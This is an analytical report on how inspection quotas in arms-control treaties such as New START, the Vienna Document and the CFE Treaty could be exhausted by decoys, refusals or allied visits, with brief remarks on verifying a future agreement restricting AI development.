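# Designing challenge-inspection quotas and cost rules to resist deliberate exhaustion

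## What is an inspection quota, and how could it be exhausted on purpose?

An inspection quota is a limit in an arms control agreement on how many inspections a state must accept in a given period, usually a year. Negotiators have put such limits into agreements on nuclear missiles, tanks and artillery, military exercises, and chemical plants. The limit protects the state that receives the inspectors. A state that is secretly breaking the agreement can also exploit it, because inspectors who have used up their visits on the wrong places cannot go to the right one until the next period begins. An agreement restricting the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would have the same problem if it capped visits to data centres.

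### How states check one another

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable when it was confident it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. No single method provides that confidence, so agreements combine several.

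Inspection usually starts with a declaration, in which each state reports what it has and where. A declared site is a place that a state has reported in this way and opened to routine inspection. A state can lie in its declaration, but *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives two reasons why this is awkward. The government needs accurate figures for its own use, so it would have to keep a second set of accounts, and other governments will compare whatever it reports with their own intelligence.

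Much of that intelligence comes from national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own monitoring from outside, such as by satellites and seismic stations. The phrase dates from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union pressed for a definition. American officials did not want to discuss their more sensitive systems, and the treaty might not have protected any system left off a list from interference.

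Routine inspections check the declarations on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks civilian nuclear material, carried out 2,499 inspections at 670 facilities in 1997, according to *Disarmament Forum* (1999), a journal of the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. States accept these inspections fairly easily because they carry no accusation, but they cover only sites the state has declared. A violator who expects regular inspections at a declared plant will do the forbidden work somewhere else. Routine inspections are partly intended to have this effect. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study for the US Congress of the forthcoming START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, pointed out that frequent and thorough inspection of known sites may drive cheating off site, where it could cost more and be harder to do.

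A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a site where one party suspects a violation, whether or not the state has declared the site. American writers of the 1980s called it a suspect-site inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, allows such inspections, although in 1985 SIPRI had rated the prospects of any such scheme as virtually nil. Inspectors can arrive in the country as little as twelve hours after notice and then negotiate how much they may see. The host may shroud equipment and shield documents that have no bearing on the suspicion.

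In *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study, Lippitz and Strait (1989) assumed that national technical means would identify suspect sites. They noted that these means will more often detect a related object or activity than the forbidden weapon itself, so inspectors often set out on ambiguous evidence. A state could exploit this with a decoy, a site or activity staged to look like a violation so that it draws an inspection.

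### Why states limit the visits

Senators asked the Office of Technology Assessment what kind of "anytime, anywhere" inspections START might need, and how many. The office concluded that unlimited inspections might help deter Soviet cheating but seemed impractical because they would maximize every cost of inspection.

The main concern about hosting inspections was the loss of secrets, since a visitor who comes to look for missiles may also learn about classified hardware or a company's industrial processes. The next was money, most of which goes on protecting those secrets. The US agency that carried out inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) spent about $40 million a year on them directly. Preparing some tens of American sites for possible Soviet visits might cost a few hundred million dollars, and preparing many hundreds could cost tens of billions.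 Visits also interrupt the normal work of factories and bases. The United States had to accept these burdens to gain the inspection rights it wanted, because a reciprocal treaty requires a state to allow the same inspections it demands of others.

States can also request inspections in bad faith. SIPRI observed that a state may request one to harass or embarrass another, and that a state wanting to leave a treaty could make false challenges so that it can blame the other side for the treaty's collapse. Critics of the Chemical Weapons Convention feared "fishing expeditions" for commercial secrets. Leslie-Anne Levy, writing in the UNIDIR journal, found no such abuse in the convention's first two years, but this offers little reassurance because no state had yet requested a challenge inspection.

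A cap on inspections limits all of these harms. A state's passive quota is the number of inspections it must accept in a given period, and its active quota is the number it may carry out. States participating in the Vienna Document, a set of European commitments on military openness, accept up to three inspections of their military sites a year, according to the OSCE, the regional security organisation behind it. START gave each party a combined quota of 15 inspections a year for updating declared data and visiting suspect sites, according to a summary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Some agreements also give the inspected state a right of refusal, which allows it to turn down a particular inspection.

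The Office of Technology Assessment looked for a way to calculate how many inspections would give a chosen level of confidence, but found one only for limited cases, such as sampling deployed missiles in a known area. For suspect sites, the parties negotiate a number that balances their wish to inspect others against their reluctance to be inspected, and that number may not leave room for wasted inspections.

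### The exhaustion strategy

Exhaustion means using up the other side's permitted inspections, money or inspectors' time so that the real violation goes unvisited. With decoys, a deliberate attempt would run as follows:

1. The violator creates several sites that look suspicious from outside and contain nothing forbidden.
2. The other side notices them and spends its challenge inspections there.
3. The real violation carries on at a place that nobody visits, at least until the next quota period.
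4. The violator cites the empty visits as proof of good faith and treats any further request as harassment.

The second step depends on how the inspecting side decides where to go. Lippitz and Strait modelled an inspector who requests a visit whenever monitoring detects either a forbidden item or something related to one. They assumed that visits were politically neutral and cost much less than responding to a violation. The rule makes sense under those assumptions, but it becomes dangerous under a tight quota. An inspector who follows up every ambiguous sign lets the other side choose where the visits go, and each added decoy lowers the chance that a given visit falls on the real site.

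An inspection that finds nothing proves very little. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, wrote in the UNIDIR journal that an inspection can confirm only that nothing irregular appears to be happening at one location at one moment, which is not enough to infer that the whole state is in compliance. Yet finding nothing may still weaken the political case for further action. In Lippitz and Strait's model, which covers a single site, a visit that fails to confirm a suspicion removes the inspector's justification for acting on it. Strictly, an empty warehouse in one province is no evidence about a tunnel in another, but a government that has made three accusations and found nothing will have trouble winning support for a fourth.

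Exhausting the quota lets a violator keep inspectors out without having to refuse an inspection. A state that refuses invites the conclusion that it has something to hide, even if its reason is innocent, such as protecting a lawful military secret. SIPRI cites an account of American planning in which the refusal would itself have been the breach, with inspection serving more as a "trigger mechanism" than as a way of gathering information. Once the quota is used up, the violator can turn inspectors away within the rules.

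The strategy is risky for the cheater, however. The Office of Technology Assessment compared monitoring to assembling a puzzle from many pieces, some of which a cheater may hide or fake. Because the collection methods are secret, the cheater cannot know which pieces the other side is gathering, and a false picture gets harder to keep consistent as the number and variety of pieces grow. Every decoy also brings foreign inspectors into the country, and if they can prove the decoy was staged, they have evidence of bad faith.

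That argument applies better to some deceptions than others. Misleading a rival about the size of an entire missile force requires maintaining a coherent false picture for years, whereas a decoy only has to look suspicious until inspectors commit a visit to it. Ambiguity is common anyway, because states lawfully camouflage military activities that no treaty restricts, and SIPRI saw no easy way for an outside observer to distinguish this from concealment of a violation. The difficulty of deception is therefore a reason to expect few decoys, or crude ones, but these might still exhaust a quota of three or five visits.

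### Three budgets that can run out

The legal quota is the easiest budget to see, because both sides can count it and it resets on a known date. Where routine and challenge visits count against the same quota, as they did under START, visiting a decoy also leaves the inspecting side with one fewer visit for declared sites.

An inspection budget can run out before the quota does. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, budgeted about $30 million for some 300 inspections in 1999, or roughly $100,000 each, according to Levy in the UNIDIR journal. Most were routine inspections of sites that their operators had already described, whereas a challenge inspection of an undeclared site needs a full set of equipment because the team cannot know what it will find.

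Inspectors' time is the third budget. The same organisation then had nearly 200 inspectors, each spending more than 120 days a year in the field, or roughly 24,000 inspector-days. Each inspection took several weeks to prepare. Some visits would take far more time than others. SIPRI describes a plan for checking a suspicious tremor under a nuclear test ban that called for about 20 people on site for roughly six weeks. Drilling for proof would have added four to six months. Inspections can also cluster. The new American inspection agency averaged two a day through July and August 1988, according to an account published by the National Academies, because it had 60 days to complete the first inventory under the INF Treaty. A false alarm in such a busy month would displace more work than one in a quiet month.

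Inspectors' time may be the scarcest of the three in an agreement on AI. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put the pay of today's nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI systems. An inspectorate that paid today's salaries would be competing for those engineers at about a quarter of their pay or less. One possible remedy is a quota refund, a rule that an inspection of a proven decoy does not count against the quota. A refund would restore the legal allowance, but not the money or the weeks of work spent on the inspection.

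### Four routes to exhaustion

Ordinary heavy use can exhaust a quota without anyone planning it. Interfax's *Defense Ministry* (2014) reported that other states had committed Russia's entire Vienna Document quota for 2014 by 19 March. A violator can wait for a quota like this to run out.

Refusals and delays keep inspectors out without using up the quota. This route has the best documented recent history. In early 2022, before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would no longer host Vienna Document visits and cited the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023). The US State Department (2025) found that Armenia, Poland, Russia and Tajikistan still had official pandemic pauses in place at the end of 2024. Poland's inclusion suggests that not every pause is a pretext, and Tajikistan accepted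 an inspection when Greece and the United States requested one. But a long pause can discourage requests, and no state tried to carry out a verification visit in Armenia, Poland or Russia that year.

A state's allies can also exhaust its passive quota, less visibly, if their visits count towards it. They can take up places that a rival would have used and report nothing. The treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy equipment, made this possible. It divided its members into two groups, broadly NATO and the former Warsaw Pact, and allowed each state up to five inspections a year inside its own group. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification* explains that a group's passive quota could therefore be larger than the number of visits open to the other side. NATO's members agreed not to inspect one another, according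 to a history on the Federation's website, so they left those places free for the other group. Searches of open sources found no documented case of allies filling a quota to shut rivals out.

They also found no documented case of a state staging suspicious sites as decoys to use up a treaty quota. The Office of Technology Assessment treated faked evidence as something a cheater might try. Its public summary gives no historical example, although the full report was secret.

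The lack of a known case is weak evidence that the tactic would fail. A successful decoy would appear in the record as a suspicion that an inspection had cleared up, and a government that recognized a decoy might keep quiet to protect its sources. States have also had few occasions to try the tactic. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that formal challenge inspections have tended to go unused when a great power backs the suspected violator, and a state has no reason to build decoys if nobody is using the right to inspect.

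## What did the fixed yearly quotas of New START and the Vienna Document allow?

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, let each side make 18 inspections a year. The Vienna Document obliges each participating state to accept three a year. Neither number changed with the level of suspicion. New START inspectors could visit only places that the other side had declared, so a decoy anywhere else could not attract them. The Vienna Document lets a state choose to inspect an area that worries it. In 2014, other states used up their inspections of Russia within the first three months of the year.

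### Eighteen inspections under New START

New START entered into force in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. A missile counted as deployed while it was in an operational launcher. When a crew removed it for maintenance, its owner had five days to report the change, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. Each year, each side could make ten Type One inspections at sites with deployed weapons and eight Type Two inspections at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*.

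In a Type One inspection, the team visited a missile, submarine or air base and checked the declared numbers of weapons there. At a missile or submarine base, it also chose one missile at short notice and counted the warheads on it. The host could cover the re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, as long as inspectors could still count them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Each re-entry vehicle needed its own cover so that the host could not hide two under one. Inspectors could also use radiation detectors to confirm that an object the host called non-nuclear really was. Type Two inspections checked the declared data on weapons in places such as storage sites.

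Counting the warheads on one missile per visit is a form of sampling. Russia had 517 deployed missiles and bombers in March 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*, and American inspectors could count the warheads on at most ten missiles a year. If a tenth of the missiles secretly carried extra warheads and the inspectors chose ten at random, their chance of finding at least one violation would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A cheater could not reduce that chance much with decoys, because the inspectors chose from the cheater's own declared list of missiles, and the treaty limited its length.

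START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) argued that New START's 18 would yield as much information. Under START I, inspectors needed one visit to check a base's declared data and another to count warheads, whereas a Type One inspection under New START did both. Counting each of the ten Type One inspections twice and adding the eight Type Two inspections gives 28. American inspectors also had half as many facilities to cover, because Russia had closed many of its own and START I had included sites in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

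| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice inspections a year | 28 | 18 |
| Facilities for US inspectors to cover | about 70 | 35 |
| Inspections per facility | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Inspections per facility, counting each Type One twice | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Inspectors also learned more from each warhead count under New START than under START I. START I had assigned the same number of warheads to every missile of a given type, however many each one carried. Its last data exchange, in July 2009, put the American total above 5,900, while the Pentagon said the true figure was below 2,200. New START inspectors compared the number of warheads declared for a particular missile with what they saw on it.

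The Union of Concerned Scientists published its comparison to argue for the new system while the Senate was considering the treaty. Its arithmetic holds for information about known bases, but cutting the number of visits from 28 to 18 also reduces the number of places inspectors could reach from 28 to 18. That loss would matter more to an inspector searching for something hidden.

### Why a decoy could not draw a New START inspection

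START I allowed suspect-site inspections only at three sites specified in the treaty for each party, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, and these visits counted toward START's combined quota of 15. A decoy anywhere else would not have drawn a suspect-site inspection.

New START dropped challenge inspections, so neither side could send inspectors to an undeclared site on suspicion of a violation. Article XI allowed Type One inspections at missile, submarine and air bases, and Type Two inspections at other listed facilities. Type Two inspections also covered formerly declared facilities, so that inspectors could confirm that closed sites had stayed closed.

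This protected the quota from decoys at undeclared sites, but it also meant that inspectors could not visit such a site to check for a real violation. The two governments relied on tracking to compensate. Every missile carried a unique identifier. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, so that the United States had time to observe its departure by satellite. Russia then had to report the missile's later movements. By March 2021 the two sides had exchanged 21,727 notifications, about 66 for every inspection. A satellite photograph of a missile where the records showed none would be evidence of a violation, even without an inspection.

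A host could still try to steer inspectors between declared sites, for instance by creating unusual activity at one base to keep them away from another. It would gain less than it would from a decoy under a challenge system, because the diverted inspectors would still count warheads and check data at a base they needed to inspect anyway.

### Nine years of full use, then none

Both sides used all 18 inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. A later official tally, *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* (2012), lists 14 of 18 inspections for the United States (nine Type One and five Type Two) and 12 for Russia (seven Type One and five Type Two).

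Those figures are dated 18 October 2012, and the treaty year ran until the following February. With 70% of the year gone, the United States had used 78% of its allowance and Russia 67%. Both almost certainly used the rest, since the Arms Control Association reported a total of 252 inspections in early 2018, which is exactly seven years at 36 a year for the two sides together. The final total was 328, equal to nine full years and four more inspections in the tenth.

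An unused inspection is valuable during the year because the other side cannot know where it will be used, but it expires at the end of the year because the annual allowance does not carry over. It therefore makes sense to hold some inspections back and use them before the deadline, and the 2012 tally fits that pattern. The record cannot show how large a reserve a state needs when it faces false alarms, because New START inspectors had no undeclared suspect sites to investigate.

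In February 2012, Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, told reporters that when Russia declared an inspection, the United States would declare one about a day later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The two governments matched each other's visits and used the full allowance every year, treating the quota as a routine to complete. Suspicion does not seem to have set the pace of visits, so a decoy would have had little influence on their schedule.

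New START inspections stopped at the end of March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia and the United States nevertheless extended the treaty in February 2021 for five years, the longest extension its text allowed. In August 2022 Russia announced that it was suspending inspections, saying that American travel restrictions imposed after the invasion of Ukraine kept its inspectors out of the United States. It turned back an American team that month, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. Russia then called off a November meeting in Egypt on restarting inspections, and in February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. The United States responded in June by revoking Russian inspectors' visas. At the end of 2024 the US State Department (2025) still could not certify that Russia was complying.

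New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had been the last nuclear arms control agreement in force between the United States and Russia since the INF Treaty ended in 2019, and searches of open sources found no successor that restores inspections. Over its 15 years, New START allowed 540 inspections, and the two sides carried out 328. The pandemic and then the political breakdown prevented the other 212, so better counting rules would not have saved any of them.

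### Three visits for 56 states to share

The Vienna Document, a political commitment among 57 states, provides for two kinds of visit. According to *The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov, 2019), a paper for the Russian think tank PIR Center, every state must accept three inspections a year, whatever its size. In each inspection, a team looks over a chosen area for military activity. Each state must also accept between one and 15 evaluation visits, which check the data it has declared about its forces. The number of evaluation visits depends on how many military units the state has, a principle that the CFE Treaty applied more widely.

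A host must accept three inspections a year and may accept more, but other states cannot insist on a fourth. Sources therefore describe the figure accurately both as "at least three" and as "up to three". According to the OSCE, some sensitive areas are off limits.

A Vienna Document inspection is much closer to a challenge inspection than anything in New START, because the requesting state chooses the area. That choice also makes the inspection easier to misdirect. The shared quota adds to the problem. Under New START, each side had its own 18 visits, so the United States could save one for January because no other state could use it. Under the Vienna Document, the three inspections of Russia are open to 56 other states. A state that waits may lose its chance to another, so each has a reason to ask early.

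### How Russia's 2014 quota ran out

In early 2014, Russia held large military exercises in its northwest. Latvia, which borders that region, and Switzerland each carried out one inspection during that period, according to Brookings' *The Vienna Document, the Open Skies Treaty and the Ukraine Crisis*. Other states used both of that year's evaluation visits on the same exercises. One inspection remained when Russia massed an estimated 40,000 troops near Ukraine's eastern border. Russia gave no advance notice of this build-up, although the Vienna Document requires 42 days' notice of most activities involving 9,000 troops or more.

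Ukraine used the last inspection in the quota. It sent four inspectors for two days to inspect about 13,000 square kilometres of the Belgorod and Kursk regions by road and helicopter, TASS reported. That is less than a quarter of the two regions' area. On 19 March, the day after Russia annexed Crimea and with 287 days left in the year, the Russian official in charge of the visits told Interfax that this inspection would be the last of 2014.

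The exercises in the northwest were real. Brookings treated them as separate from the build-up near Ukraine, and nothing suggests that Russia held them to attract inspectors. But they had much the same effect as decoys, because they drew most of the year's visits away from the area near Ukraine, where inspections mattered in March. A state that wanted this result could hold a large lawful exercise in January, and inspectors could not expose it as a fake. A quota refund for proven decoys would not help, because the exercise would be real.

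Visits by a host's allies count against its Vienna Document quota because the inspection rule, as Shakirov summarizes it, covers requests from any participating state. A visit by Belarus would therefore have used up one of the three inspections in Russia's quota. In 2014, however, a NATO member, a neutral country and Ukraine carried out the three inspections.

The limit held for the rest of the year. Shakirov cites an OSCE count of five verification visits in Russia by the end of October, which matches the three inspections and two evaluation visits that other states had already claimed by March. Eleven states took part in those five visits, so some teams included inspectors from more than one country. Joint teams ease the shortage a little, because several governments can see the same place in one visit.

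Over the same period, 27 states carried out 19 visits in Ukraine. A state must accept at most 18 visits a year, including up to 15 evaluation visits, so Ukraine must have accepted some voluntarily. Russia could have done the same, but Brookings saw no sign that it would. Voluntary visits are a poor safeguard against quota exhaustion because a host with something to hide is the least likely to offer them.

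The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, made up for part of the loss. It gave its members a set number of observation flights over one another's territory, and these did not count against the Vienna Document quota. On 20 March, the day after the Russian announcement, the United States and Germany made a joint flight over Russia under the treaty. Ukraine made another under a clause for voluntary flights. The treaty limited camera resolution, and a flight cannot do everything a ground team can, but a state with two separate quotas could still observe after the first ran out.

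Three visits might have been enough if the quota had been released in portions, so that at least one visit could not be used during the winter exercises. Events in 2021 suggest that the timing of visits matters as much as their number. When Russian forces gathered near Ukraine that year, Russia refused to answer Ukraine's formal request for an explanation but accepted a Swiss inspection in the Voronezh and Belgorod regions, according to the Arms Control Association. The quota was the same size as in 2014, but this time a visit was still available for the border area.

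Western governments tried to strengthen the Vienna Document after 2014, but changes need the agreement of every participating state. A meeting in November 2016 ended without agreement because Russia wanted to concentrate on carrying out the existing text, so the quota stayed at three. Since Russia stopped hosting visits in 2022, Western states have also stopped requesting them. Graef (2025), writing for the European Leadership Network, notes that EU and NATO members now rule out military inspections in Russia and Belarus as part of their refusal to carry on "business as usual" during the war.

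## How did the CFE Treaty decide how many inspections a state owed and which ones counted?

The CFE Treaty set each state's inspection quota as a percentage of the military units and depots it had declared. Challenge inspections counted toward this quota but had their own lower limit. In the treaty's final period, a state with 1,000 declared units owed 150 inspections a year, of which at most 34 could be challenge inspections. Decoys at undeclared places could use up those 34 inspections but not the other 116. A violator could also protect a hidden site more simply, by using its right to refuse any particular challenge inspection.

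### A percentage of declared units

Twenty-two states signed the treaty in Paris in November 1990. It limited tanks, artillery, armoured combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The quota rules are in the treaty's *Protocol on Inspection*, available online from the Federation of American Scientists.

The protocol based the quota on "objects of verification". An object was usually a brigade, regiment or air wing that held equipment limited by the treaty, but storage sites, repair units, training establishments and military airfields could count too. One base might contain several objects. Each inspection covered one object and the parts of the base that belonged to no single unit.

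| Period | Passive quota, as a share of declared objects | Limit on challenge inspections, as a share of the quota | Result for 1,000 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% | 15% | 200, including up to 30 challenge |
| Each of the next three years | 10% | 15% | 100, including up to 15 challenge |
| Next 120 days | 20% | 15% | 200, including up to 30 challenge |
| Every year after that | 15% | 23% | 150, including up to 34 challenge |

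According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Periods*, negotiators chose to sample 20% of sites during the 120-day baseline period because they saw no way to visit them all in that time. The rate fell during the next three years, while states destroyed their surplus weapons. Inspectors could also watch that destruction without a quota, and states could not refuse them.

*Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991) reports that NATO wanted a formula based on a country's area and the amount of limited equipment there, while the Warsaw Pact preferred to count units, storage sites and training camps. Independent estimates suggested that NATO's formula would produce about 350 inspections a year at NATO facilities and 800 at Warsaw Pact ones. The negotiators settled on counting units. In February 1991 NATO's members declared 1,899 objects and the eastern states 1,507,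 which at 15% comes to about 285 and 226 inspections a year. Counting units therefore meant that NATO would host more inspections than the eastern states, the reverse of what was estimated under its own formula.

### What decoys could and could not use up

Take a state in the final period with 1,000 declared objects, all on its own territory, and no foreign forces stationed there.

1. Its passive quota is 15% of 1,000, or 150 inspections a year.
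2. Its limit on challenge inspections is 23% of 150, which is 34.5.
3. The protocol gave no rule for fractions. An American commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, argues for rounding down, since rounding up would exceed the quota. That leaves 34.

Suppose this state stages suspicious activity at dozens of undeclared places and inspectors visit 34 of them. The inspectors then have no challenge inspections left for the year, so a secret tank depot is safe from them. The decoys do limited damage to routine inspection, because inspectors can still make 116 visits to declared sites. If ten of the 1,000 declared units secretly hold extra tanks, 116 random visits have about a 71% chance of finding at least one of the ten, compared with about 80% for 150 visits.

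They do far more damage to the search for undeclared sites. The separate limit on challenge inspections protects routine inspections, but it lets a violator stop challenge inspections by attracting just 34 visits. Without the limit, the violator would need to attract 150 visits to exhaust the quota.

The protocol also did not reserve those 34 visits for suspected sites. According to the Federation of American Scientists commentary, inspecting states could use unused challenge inspections at declared sites. If they made all 150 visits at declared sites by October, the host could refuse nearly every challenge request for the rest of the year. The protocol's only protection against this was a minimum of one challenge inspection a year, which applied regardless of the other quota calculations.

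### Declaring more units, or fewer

A cheating state might pad its declaration with harmless units to make the bad ones harder to find. This works under a fixed quota. If the state in the example declared 2,000 units instead of 1,000 and still owed 150 inspections, the chance of finding at least one of the ten bad units would fall from 80% to about 54%. Under the CFE formula, the quota would double to 300 and the chance would stay at about 80%.

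Padding could not exhaust the legal quota, because the quota grew automatically, but it would strain the inspectors' time and money. The inspectorate did not grow automatically with the quota, and 300 visits need roughly twice as many inspectors as 150. The inspecting state also had to pay for its team's travel to the host country.

A state could reduce the number of inspections it owed by declaring fewer objects. The data the Soviet Union handed over at the signing listed a third fewer objects than its representatives had disclosed during the talks, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This cut its inspections by a third. In the two months before the signing, satellites had shown the Soviet army moving thousands of pieces of equipment east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area. This was legal because nobody had yet signed the treaty.

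The Soviet military had also reassigned some forces to naval infantry and coastal defence, and argued that the treaty did not cover them. The United States counted naval infantry's tanks towards the limits, but even on its reading, naval infantry units were not objects of verification. They therefore did not add to the quota, and inspectors could reach them only through a challenge inspection, which the host could refuse. The dispute took seven months to settle and delayed ratification.

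A state could also lawfully reduce its quota by treating battalions within 15 kilometres of one another, or of their brigade's headquarters, as part of the brigade, so that several objects counted as one. The protocol partly offset this by letting inspectors visit all of an object's separate locations in the same country during a single inspection.

### Which visits counted

| Event | Counts towards the total quota | Counts towards the challenge limit |
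|---|---|---|
| Inspection of a declared object | Yes | No |
| Challenge inspection | Yes | Yes |
| Challenge request that the host refuses | No | No |
| Inspection cancelled because a delay outside the inspecting state's control kept the team from its first site | No | No |
| Challenge inspection cancelled after the host delays access for more than four hours | No, on the American reading | No, on the American reading |
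| Inspection of weapons being destroyed | No | No |

These rules prevented a host from using up the quota through obstruction. If the host stalled the team on the road or held it outside a building for half a day, the inspecting state could cancel the visit without losing it from its quota. The four-hour rule is less certain, because the protocol let inspectors cancel but did not mention the quota. The American commentary inferred that a cancelled visit, like a refused one, should not count.

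The protocol restored quota for visits that inspectors could not carry out, but not for those that went ahead and found nothing. An inspection of an empty warehouse used as much quota as one that found 50 hidden tanks, even if the inspectors could prove that the host had staged the warehouse to attract them.

A team could spend at most 24 hours on a challenge inspection, compared with 48 hours at a declared site, and no more than ten days in the country on one trip. A host had to admit only two teams at a time, or a number equal to 2% of its inspections if that was larger (three in the example of 150). In a crisis, a few well-timed decoys could occupy all the permitted teams for a day or two without coming close to exhausting the yearly quota.

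### Sixty-five square kilometres

A challenge inspection could cover no more than 65 square kilometres, with no two points more than 16 kilometres apart. Under the Vienna Document, Ukrainian inspectors covered an area 200 times that size in Russia in 2014. All 34 challenge inspections in the example would together cover at most 2,210 square kilometres. Inspectors could not search a country this way, so they needed to know in advance, from satellites or other intelligence, roughly where to look.

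Under the size limit, inspectors can check two suspicious buildings in the same valley with one visit, so a violator has to spread its decoys out to make each one use up a visit. But inspectors cannot counter this by drawing a larger area that covers several distant suspicious sites.

A few days before the signing, negotiators had expected a limit of 100 square kilometres on the area of a challenge inspection. Koulik and Kokoski report a worry that areas of that size in Germany could include several countries' facilities, so that visits to them would use up too much of Germany's quota. A challenge inspection always counted against the quota of the state where it took place, even if inspectors visited only a building used by an ally.

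### The right of refusal

The United States had 169 objects of verification under the treaty but used more than 1,500 sites in Europe, some of them with classified programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Liaison Officer Requirement*. Most of those sites could be inspected only through a challenge inspection, which a state could request without a council's approval or a stated reason. The host could refuse, which protected it against inspectors looking for something other than the weapons the treaty limited.

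After the inspectors named an area, the host had two hours to answer. If it refused, it had to provide "all reasonable assurance" that the area held no limited equipment. The protocol did not define this assurance, except that the host had to show inspectors any limited equipment held by internal security forces in the treaty's northern and southern flank zones. The inspectors could then name another area, switch to a declared site or go home.

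A refused request did not count toward the quota, so a host could not exhaust the quota by refusing, but it could still keep inspectors away from any place it chose. The Federation of American Scientists commentary concludes that states had only a right to request challenge inspections, and that a state that consistently refused them could be said to be acting in bad faith.

A violator with decoys could avoid that charge by accepting every request to visit a decoy and refusing only the request that named the real site. In the example, it might accept 34 challenge inspections and refuse one. Its record would look cooperative, it would easily have met the minimum of one accepted visit, and its challenge allowance would be gone. Refusing the 35th request after accepting 34 would draw attention to that site, but it would not prove a violation, because a host may have an innocent reason to refuse.

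A violator hiding equipment at undeclared sites could therefore either refuse an inspection or use decoys to exhaust the quota. Refusal was easier, which may be one reason a CFE state would not have bothered with decoys. An agreement that abolished the right of refusal would make decoys more attractive.

### Limits on who could inspect

No state had to accept more than half its yearly quota from any one country, which is 75 visits in the example. This stopped any single country, whether rival or friend, from using up the whole quota. According to the American commentary, the limit mainly restricted the Soviet Union, which had about 60% of the eastern group's objects and claimed only half of that group's inspections for the opening period.

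Visits by allies were harder to control. A state could inspect each member of its own group up to five times a year, and these inspections counted against the host's quota. In the six-member eastern group, a host's five allies could together take up 25 places in its quota each year. Koulik and Kokoski calculated that the six states could use up as many as 150 inspections a year on one another. Applying the final-period rate of 15% to the declarations of February 1991 shows that the effect depended on the host's size.

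| Eastern state | Declared objects | Yearly quota at 15% | Share that five allies could fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 58 | 8 | All |
| Bulgaria | 93 | 13 | All |
| Romania | 127 | 19 | All |
| Poland | 134 | 20 | All |
| Czechoslovakia | 185 | 27 | 93% |
| Soviet Union | 910 | 136 | 18% |

The limit of five visits protected NATO's access to the Soviet Union, where it most wanted to look, but did little to protect access to the smaller states. Capping the combined visits of a host's allies at a share of the host's quota would have protected access to both.

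The treaty forbade states to use their inspection rights to "elude" the aims of verification. That ban covered sham inspections between allies, but enforcing it required proving motive, and an ally could always claim that it wanted to check the figures. Politics provided better protection, because by early 1991 Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Poland were pressing for all the treaty's members to share their inspection results and had little reason to shield Soviet forces from NATO.

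Each group divided its inspections among its own members. The negotiators could not agree on a formula for active quotas and deliberately left the point vague. NATO's members announced active quotas that added up to more than the eastern states had to accept, so that any ally could take up a visit another did not use. Once a host's passive quota was full, the remaining claims could not be used. NATO set up a committee to allocate the visits and avoid a rush like the one for Vienna Document inspections in Russia in 2014.

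### What analysts said about the size of the quota

While the talks were still going on, American analysts studied how many baseline inspections NATO should ask for. Strait and Sicherman, in *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation*, which a library catalogue dates to 2008, identified four policy decisions that would determine the number:

- how likely inspectors should be to detect a violation, and how likely to accuse the other side falsely
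- how much intrusion at home was worth accepting for better verification
- how large a hidden force would matter militarily
- how far each ally would coordinate with the others and rely on their inspections

The first decision involves a trade-off that Lippitz and Strait had put into a formula. A state has reason to comply as long as

x(1 − V₂) + yV₃ > 1

Here x is the chance that inspectors catch a violation, and y is the chance that they correctly clear a state that complies. Each outcome has a value to the state, from 0 for a false accusation to 1 for undetected cheating. V₂ is the value of cheating and being caught, and V₃ is the value of complying and having the other side accept it. Suppose V₂ is 0.3 and V₃ is 0.7. If inspectors clear an honest state 95% of the time, they must catch a violator at least 48% of the time to deter it. Decoys reduce x by drawing visits away from the violation.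 If inspectors respond by making accusations on weaker evidence, they reduce y, which can also cause deterrence to fail.

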